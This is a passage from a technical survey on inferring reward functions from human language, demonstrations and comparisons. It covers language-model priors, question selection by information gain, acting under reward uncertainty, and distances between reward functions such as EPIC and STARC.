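where $R$ is the reward function learned in training, which never changes, and $f$ substitutes familiar objects for new ones. A robot that learned to pack a paintbrush, and inferred that the person was packing art supplies, will also pack modelling clay.

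Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, comparing it with substitution by visual similarity, by similarity of descriptions, and by a language model that had not been told the intent. GIFT predicted which route the person would prefer 20 per cent better than the best alternative for packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer, and 7 per cent better for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The simpler measures made predictable mistakes, such as matching a paintbrush with a toothbrush, which looks similar and has a similar name, rather than with modelling clay.

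The level of generality matters a great deal because a language model could infer either "avoid electronics" or "avoid things that a spill would ruin" from the same demonstrations, and only the second protects the carpet. This is the earlier problem of choosing a description language, except that the language model now makes the choice. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the level of generality varies unpredictably and that GIFT cannot abstain when the intent is unclear. Substitution also copies the old object's whole value, so a cheap calculator would get as much protection as a laptop.

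They prove that if similar objects have similar rewards, substituting one for another changes the reward at each step by at most a constant times their dissimilarity. But in practice the language model rates every pair as either equivalent or not, and any pair it calls equivalent has a dissimilarity of zero. The limit for that pair is then also zero, so the guarantee assumes that the language model is right.

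### A language model as the prior

A language model gives every sentence a probability, which suggests a direct way to build a prior over rewards. Describe each reward function $R$ in a sentence $u_R$, and set

$$P(R)\;\propto\;P_{\text{LM}}(u_R\mid\text{situation}).$$

Since $-\log_2$ of a probability is a length in bits, this is a description-length prior in which the model's probabilities set the lengths. For example, a model completing the sentence "When it carries coffee, the robot should avoid" might give "laptops and carpets" a probability of 0.02 and "laptops" alone 0.005. These correspond to 5.6 and 7.6 bits, so the longer phrase counts as simpler and starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, whereas counting words would make "laptops" the simpler one.

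The drawback is that these probabilities measure how likely people are to write something, and people seldom write down preferences that everyone shares. For example, "Do not pour coffee into the fish tank" has a low probability even though the preference it expresses is very common.

Researchers more often ask the language model for an answer than read its probabilities. In *QuickLAP* (2025), one language model marks the features that a remark is about, which affects the prior, and another proposes a change to the reward weights. The method treats the proposed change as a noisy measurement and combines it with physical corrections in a single Bayesian update. It resembles the 2020 regression on sentiment, but uses a language model instead of word lists.

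A language model can also write the whole reward function as code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in an evolutionary search for programs that explain an expert's behaviour. People can read and check the resulting reward function, and it led to strong policies on simulated robots and phone tasks. The search can only find programs that the language model generates, so the model's outputs act as an implicit prior.

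*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows how such a prior can fail. The researchers froze a reward function written by a language model and added a learned correction to it. On Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, this reward function was the best of the three starting points they tried. On a walking task, the language model picked the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still. The correction had to cancel part of the prior before the robot could learn to walk, and learning was slower than with a crude reward for staying upright. People describing what they want also find it easier to say what matters than how to trade it off.

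Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the prior. A language model reads pairs of options, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth and humour. Each quality becomes a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space that represents the options, so the method describes a person's taste with ten weights instead of 4,096.

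After each choice, the program shows three inferences, for example that the person likes suspense, and the person can edit them. The edits give a rough estimate $\bar\theta$ of the weights. The final weights $\theta$ minimise

$$-\sum_t\log P(y_t\mid\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\;+\;\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the person's $t$-th choice. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model, the second prefers small weights, and the third is a Gaussian prior centred on what the person said.

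About 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and about 450 others chose between films. With the ten named qualities, the model predicted unseen choices better than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Ten directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible did as well as the named qualities on films, but not on dilemmas. Editing the inferences helped most after the first few choices. For dilemmas, it still added 2.3 to 4.5 points at the end, depending on the form of editing.

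### Summaries of many choices

The same tools can work in the other direction, from a large set of choices to a few sentences that explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the list of principles $c$ that solves

$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n,$$

where $p_o$ is the set of people's original choices and $p_M(c)$ the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the list. The limit of $n$ principles is a blunt simplicity prior. Every list up to that length is equally acceptable, and every longer one is excluded.

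1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison.
4. The program discards principles that rarely apply or do not help, and keeps the $n$ with the most correct votes minus wrong ones.

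Leaving out the testing and filtering hurt the results most. A language model can easily propose plausible reasons, but the list is useful because those reasons are checked against the data.

In their most informative test, Findeis and colleagues took 65 comparisons from a standard dataset, swapped the winner and loser of each, and generated a list of principles from them. They then tested the list on 65 other reversed comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices with the list and 27 per cent without it. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. On the original choices, a list brought no improvement, because the models already matched those preferences. High agreement on ordinary choices is therefore weak evidence that a list is good, since the model could have reached it without using any of the principles.

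In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe features but not to search for them. They represent the difference between two answers as a list of numbers and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the list from a few active features. The autoencoder has 32 features, and about four are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature from examples, as in "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not match its activity. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, holding length constant.

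These features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672 across seven datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so a few readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found something similar with the same type of network: 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

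Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If the paired answers in a dataset never differ in some respect, people's choices between them can't reveal a preference about it. The method's first two steps don't use these choices, so a developer can look for such gaps before paying people to compare answers.

On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often toxic. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 per cent on a standard test of reward models, without reducing overall performance. In another dataset, annotators preferred refusals to answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Developers who mix the two datasets may be training on contradictory preferences without knowing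 it.

### How a wrong reading would come to light

The methods differ in what they take for granted about the person, how much they need from them, and what would reveal a misinterpretation.

| Method | Assumption about the person | Human evidence | What could reveal a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, coloured shapes | Positive words mean high value | Remarks over ten rounds | Critical remarks in the next round |
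| Lin and colleagues | Prompts actions and describes tastes in fixed proportions | One to six remarks, after training on about 700 games | The person rejects the flight |
| Sumers and colleagues, mushrooms | Picks the most useful sentence for the choices ahead | One sentence | Rewards from later choices |
| Hwang and colleagues | The instruction indicates what matters in the demonstration | 10 demonstrations, after training on 40 other preferences | Demonstrations that conflict with the marks |
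| Amin and colleagues | One general intent explains the demonstrations | A few demonstrations | Someone reads the inferred intent |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Can judge short statements about their own taste | 20 choices, with edits | The person's edits, and choices kept aside |
| Findeis and colleagues | A few principles account for the choices | 65 comparisons in the main test | Comparisons kept aside |
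| Movva and colleagues | A few features matter in each comparison | Large existing datasets | Descriptions that fail on new pairs |

The numbers for some methods are low partly because they leave out pretraining data. A language model that interprets one sentence correctly has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, while the hand-built models had nothing comparable.

The film experiment gives a reason for caution about checking a summary by asking people to approve it. One group could only keep or delete the program's inferences about their taste. Their edits did not improve predictions of their choices (the estimated change was −0.7 points), yet they clearly preferred the edited summaries, and the predictions based on them, to the unedited versions. Perhaps they recognised something true about themselves that a choice of what to watch "right now" does not show, or perhaps the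 summaries only matched how they like to think of themselves.

One of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied includes annotators' explanations of their choices. The autoencoder never saw these explanations, so they offer a partial check on its features. In 60 per cent of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for inactive features picked at random. Many explanations were brief or vague, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the feature was wrong.

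Testing a summary on new choices has the opposite weakness, because it rewards a summary for reproducing people's mistakes. Findeis and colleagues found that some lists included instructions for the model to prefer verbose or redundant answers. These principles fitted the data, though the annotators probably never meant to follow them. They would have passed a held-out test, but a person reading the list could remove them.

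## Asking, acting and testing while doubt remains

Someone who reads a learned list of principles can remove a bad one, but only after noticing it. Without waiting for that, a robot that still finds several reward functions plausible can ask the question whose answer would help most, and choose actions that do tolerably well whichever function is right. Someone also has to test the result before relying on it.

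### Choosing the next question

The standard rule ranks questions by expected information gain, the average number of bits of uncertainty about the reward function that an answer would remove. For a question $x$ with possible answers $y$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H\big[P(y\mid x)\big]-\sum_R P(R\mid D)\,H\big[P(y\mid R,x)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would still be to predict if we knew the reward function, because people answer noisily.

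The coffee robot has received one answer, that the person prefers avoiding both hazards to crossing both. Its options for the second question compare as follows when $\beta=2$.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid both hazards or cross both (asked again) | 0.490 | 0.478 | 0.012 |
| Avoid both hazards or cross only the laptop | 0.864 | 0.735 | 0.129 |
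| Cross only the carpet or only the laptop | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

All three reward functions predict the same answer to the first question, so almost all the uncertainty about that answer comes from noise. The laptop-only and carpet-only rewards predict opposite answers to the last question, which makes it about 35 times as informative.

Repeating a question can still be useful, because the first answer may have been a slip. If the person prefers the carpet route, asking again is worth 0.22 bits of information. It would be worth nothing if the person never slipped. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, describe a questioner that assumed answers about films were noisy, although its simulated users always answered consistently, so every repeated question wasted a turn.

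Earlier methods for language models often dropped the second term and asked the question whose answer was hardest to predict. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use a celebrity-guessing game to show why this fails. The answer to "Thrash metal or death metal?" is hard to predict, but it would be nearly as hard to predict if you knew who the celebrity was. With the full formula, GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities within 20 questions, compared with 64 with the first term alone and 45 when it was simply prompted to ask informative questions. A separate copy of a language model gave the answers, so these results may not carry over to people.

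The formula also looks only one question ahead. *CA-BED* (2026) extends the planning over several turns of a conversation. More seriously, the gain depends on the feedback model. For the person behind the chair, the formula gives the carpet-or-laptop question the same value as before, even though the answer will mislead the robot.

A question can also distinguish only between hypotheses the questioner has thought of. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) combines information gain with a prior that favours hypotheses with short English descriptions. A language model proposes a handful of hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. In a simulated shopping task, a related version of the method chose more informative questions than a prompted language model.

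The weakness shows up in a number game. People who first see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it even when later numbers point to multiples of three. The program does the same, and the effect is stronger when it holds fewer hypotheses. A questioner that has dropped the right explanation has no basis for choosing questions that would test it.

### Finding what the teacher neglected

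Whatever a teacher neglects will tend to vary from one demonstration to the next. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find the gaps. They give each feature its own reliability $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,w_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

If $\beta_i$ is near zero, every weight $w_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well. The product $\beta_i w_i$ is also near zero when the person doesn't care about the feature. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person neglected the feature or doesn't care about it, so it has to ask.

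1. A language model removes features that probably have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to a fork.
2. For each remaining feature, the robot computes the variance across the demonstrations.
3. It compares that variance with what simulated demonstrators produce when they optimise the feature and when they ignore it, then picks the most probable set of neglected features.
4. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations with that in mind.
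5. It fits one reward function to both sets of demonstrations, using a high $\beta_i$ wherever the person was probably paying attention and a low one elsewhere.

A simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the robot recovered the reward better with targeted requests than with requests about random features. Targeted requests still did better when the teacher had neglected two features, but by varying amounts.

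Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the result by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test routes. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour by 0.016. The differences were statistically reliable but small. The experimenters also supplied the correct neglected feature every time and told participants in advance that all four features mattered. The study therefore tested whether naming a feature redirects people's attention, but not whether the robot can find the neglected feature or recognise when a person doesn't care about one.

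In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot builds a new prior that keeps what it learned about well-taught features, is flat for neglected ones, and concentrates the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then automatically favours pairs of routes that differ in the neglected features.

Here the preference for simplicity applies only to features that a language model has judged irrelevant. An ordinary sparsity prior would also pull the weights of neglected features towards zero, as if the person giving feedback were indifferent to them.

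Across 20 simulated configurations, the new prior beat standard question selection by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a kitchen where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction of a utensil. If the diagnosis is wrong, the robot discards something it had learned correctly and starts out worse.

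In a second study with 12 people, the new prior and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The robot again had the correct diagnosis. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but one participant wasn't sure how heavily to weigh the named feature against the others. The simulations support this concern, since with a single neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined. Answers about that feature alone don't show how it trades off against the rest.

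### Questions in words

A question in words can raise features the designer hasn't listed, which a comparison between routes cannot do. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they wanted to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. The 388 participants included some who labelled examples or wrote a paragraph about what they wanted instead of answering questions.

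On a measure that rewards fast learning, GPT-4's questions did better than the paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, though the difference was not always statistically significant. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. A concrete case can show that people don't hold a rule they wrote down. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

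GPT-4 chose these questions by judgement, without calculating their value. Li, Chang and Garcia trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate a program that does calculate it. After ten comparisons, the film the trained model recommended was on average 10 per cent of the way down the user's ranking. The figure was 50 per cent before training and 7 per cent for the program. The skill did not transfer to a kind of task missing from the training, so a model that does well on one kind of task needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

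### Acting on the average reward

At some point the robot has to move. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it can minimise its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of starting in state $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on how often the policy visits each state. The average value over the posterior is therefore the value under the average reward:

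$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s,R)\big]=V^\pi\big(s,\mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

The loss from following $\pi$ is $V^*(s,R)-V^\pi(s,R)$. The robot's choice doesn't affect the first term, so minimising the expected loss means maximising the expected value. The best policy for $\mathbb{E}[R]$ does this from every starting state.

Their Theorem 3 extends the claim to every $p$-norm of the losses across states, but the argument supports it only for the plain sum. Suppose a robot makes one choice in each of two rooms, and each choice loses 1 point under one of two equally likely reward functions. The larger of the two losses averages 0.5 if both choices fail under the same function, but is always 1 if they fail under different functions. Both pairs of choices score the same under the average reward function. The gap doesn't matter for a robot that maximizes its expected total reward from one starting point.

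In the coffee example, suppose the person has now said they prefer the carpet route to the laptop route. The average penalty is 0.90 for crossing the laptop and 0.23 for crossing the carpet. If a shortcut across the carpet saves effort worth half a point, the robot takes it.

### A rare disaster

Suppose the room also contains a grey box that nobody has mentioned. The posterior probability is 99 per cent for a reward function that ignores the box and 1 per cent for one that subtracts 50 points for carrying coffee over it. Passing over the box saves 1 point of effort, and asking the person subtracts 0.2 points.

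| Action | Box does not matter | Box matters | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass over the box | 1 | −49 | 0.50 | 49 |
| Go around | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.79 | 0.2 |

A robot that maximises average reward goes over the box if it cannot ask. Repeating the trip doesn't spread the risk, because the same reward function is right every time. Over 100 trips, the robot either gains 100 points or loses 4,900.

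The robot would go around if the second reward function had a probability above 2 per cent. A prior that favours small numbers or few features lowers this probability. Rescaling can also hide the danger. If we scale both reward functions so that the gap between passing over and going around is 1 in each, the average for passing over becomes $0.99-0.01=0.98$, and the disaster barely affects the result.

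A cautious robot can instead maximise its reward under the worst plausible function. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of functions it takes seriously and $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, it solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ J_R(\pi).$$

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a rule of this type in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treated a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable mainly in the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer has thought about grass and dirt but not lava. The written function doesn't penalize lava, but some of the functions that fit the designer's intentions do, so the cautious robot avoids it.

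The worst-case rule is sensitive to a constant that should not matter. Adding 60 to both outcomes in the column where the box matters doesn't change the person's preferences, but the worst outcome is then 1 for passing over the box and 0 for going around, so the cautious robot passes over it. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels when we subtract one outcome from another.

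*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik, offers a compromise, which is to maximise a mixture of the overall average and the average over the worst part of the posterior. Over the worst 5 per cent of the posterior, passing over the box averages −9, so a robot that gives that average enough weight goes around.

A cautious robot gives up a point per trip by going around, which is probably unnecessary. In a house with hundreds of objects that nobody has mentioned, a robot that guards against every conceivable objection may have no acceptable route left. With the original numbers, the strict worst-case rule would not even have the robot ask about the box, because asking loses 0.2 points and going around loses none. If the robot ignores reward functions below some probability, its choice can depend on the cutoff, and a cutoff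 of 2 per cent removes the disaster from consideration.

Asking is the best action in the table by both average and regret, but the question about the box has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.415 bits for the carpet-or-laptop question. Information gain measures how much the robot learns about the reward function, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. When a mistake could be serious, it makes more sense to rank questions by how much their answers would improve the robot's actions.

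### Why held-out answers are not enough

The easiest test of a learned reward function is to hide some of the feedback and see how well the function predicts it. This catches overfitting, but the hidden feedback comes from the same people and situations as the rest. In rooms without a carpet, the laptop-only reward and "both" get identical scores. With the person behind the chair, the carpet-only reward scores higher than the true one.

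Even if the answers are correct, the test covers only the kinds of behaviour in the data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that optimising a learned reward function shifts behaviour away from that data, to where the function may be wrong. If the function is accurate on 99.9 per cent of test routes but wrongly gives a huge reward to the other 0.1 per cent, a good planner will choose those routes.

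A more direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward function and measure its regret under the true one. In a simulation, the designer knows the true function. Elsewhere, people have to inspect what the policy does, preferably with a better view than the original teachers had. The test takes a lot of resources, and a bad reward function can look safe if a weak planner fails to find the behaviour that the function rewards most. The test is also worth repeating in changed environments, which for the coffee robot means moving the laptop, adding a carpet and making the floor slippery.

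### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions directly avoids training a policy, but subtracting their values doesn't work. Doubling a reward function can put it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a distance is a pseudometric, which means it can be zero for two functions that aren't identical.

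*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first widely used one, called EPIC. It begins by removing reward shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random, and $A$ is an action drawn at random. The formula shapes the reward, using each state's average reward as its potential, and adds a constant. Versions of $R$ that differ only by shaping become the same function. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which also does not depend on scale or added constants.

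We can apply the second step to the coffee robot's four routes, since shaping adds the same amount to each route. The laptop-only reward is at distance 0 from a version five times as large, 0.38 from "both", 0.71 from the carpet-only reward and 1 from its own negative. If we remove the carpet from the room, the distance between the laptop-only reward and "both" drops to 0. A small distance in the training room therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance in another room.

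In tests, EPIC distances to the true reward function predicted how well the resulting policies performed, even in environments not used for learning. But EPIC draws the two states in a transition independently, so it also compares rewards for impossible moves, such as jumping across the room. A learned reward function hasn't been trained on such moves, so its values for them can be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses this with DARD, a distance that uses the environment's transition probabilities.

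STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, also ignores changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Let $R_1$ be the true reward function, $R_2$ the learned one, and $d$ their STARC distance. If $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. The left side is what we lose, by the true reward function, when we let the learned one persuade us to switch. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch really would be costly. EPIC has neither guarantee for regret measured on this scale.

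Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same norm. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance from the true reward function was 0.90 for a shaped copy and 1.71 for the function's negative. This ranking was sensible, but the shaped copy should have been at distance 0.

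All these distances are measured against a reference reward function, and outside simulations nobody has the true one. A practical alternative is to learn one reward function from demonstrations and another from comparisons, then measure the distance between them in the environment where the robot will work. A large distance means at least one is wrong, but both may share a mistake even when the distance is small.

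### Calibration and changed assumptions

In simulations, researchers can check a posterior's calibration against the true rewards, as in the earlier test that showed AVRIL was overconfident. With real people, they can check only its predictions of people's answers. This test is weaker because the carpet-only reward predicts the answers given from behind the chair with perfect calibration.

Language models, like other methods, need their hypotheses checked against earlier answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that contradicted answers it had already received, and became more overconfident as the conversation got longer. When they stopped filtering out the contradictory hypotheses, its success rate at guessing animals fell from 93 to 25 per cent.

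The last test is to change the assumptions and repeat the inference. Joar Skalse argues in his 2025 doctoral thesis that no feedback model will be completely free of error, so the practical question is whether plausible errors would change what the robot does. After its first two answers, the coffee robot takes the half-point shortcut across the carpet. With the other description language, which favours "both" by 4 to 1, the same answers give an average carpet penalty of 0.73, and the robot goes around. Its route depends on the prior, so it should ask about the carpet before crossing it. The same test works for $\beta$, the list of options and the interpretation of a remark.

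### A checklist

Each failure in this table leaves a sign that someone can look for before trusting a learned reward function.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The feedback leaves the reward ambiguous | Another reasonable prior predicts the same answers but changes the policy |
| The teacher neglected a feature | The feature varies across demonstrations as much as it would if the teacher had ignored it |
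| $\beta$ is too high | People contradict confident predictions more often than the model expects |
| The feedback has a systematic error | People with a different view, or another kind of feedback, support a different reward function |
| The reward function relies on a spurious cue | Changing only the length or tone of an answer changes its reward |
| The robot misread a remark | The person rejects the robot's restatement, or other readers interpret the words differently |
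| The reward function will not transfer | It is close to a rival in the training environment and far from it in the new one |
| Averaging hides a disaster | The best policy for the average reward has a huge regret under some plausible reward function |
| The model confuses wishes with mistakes | Behaviour gives no sign, but the person may reject the explanation of what they wanted |
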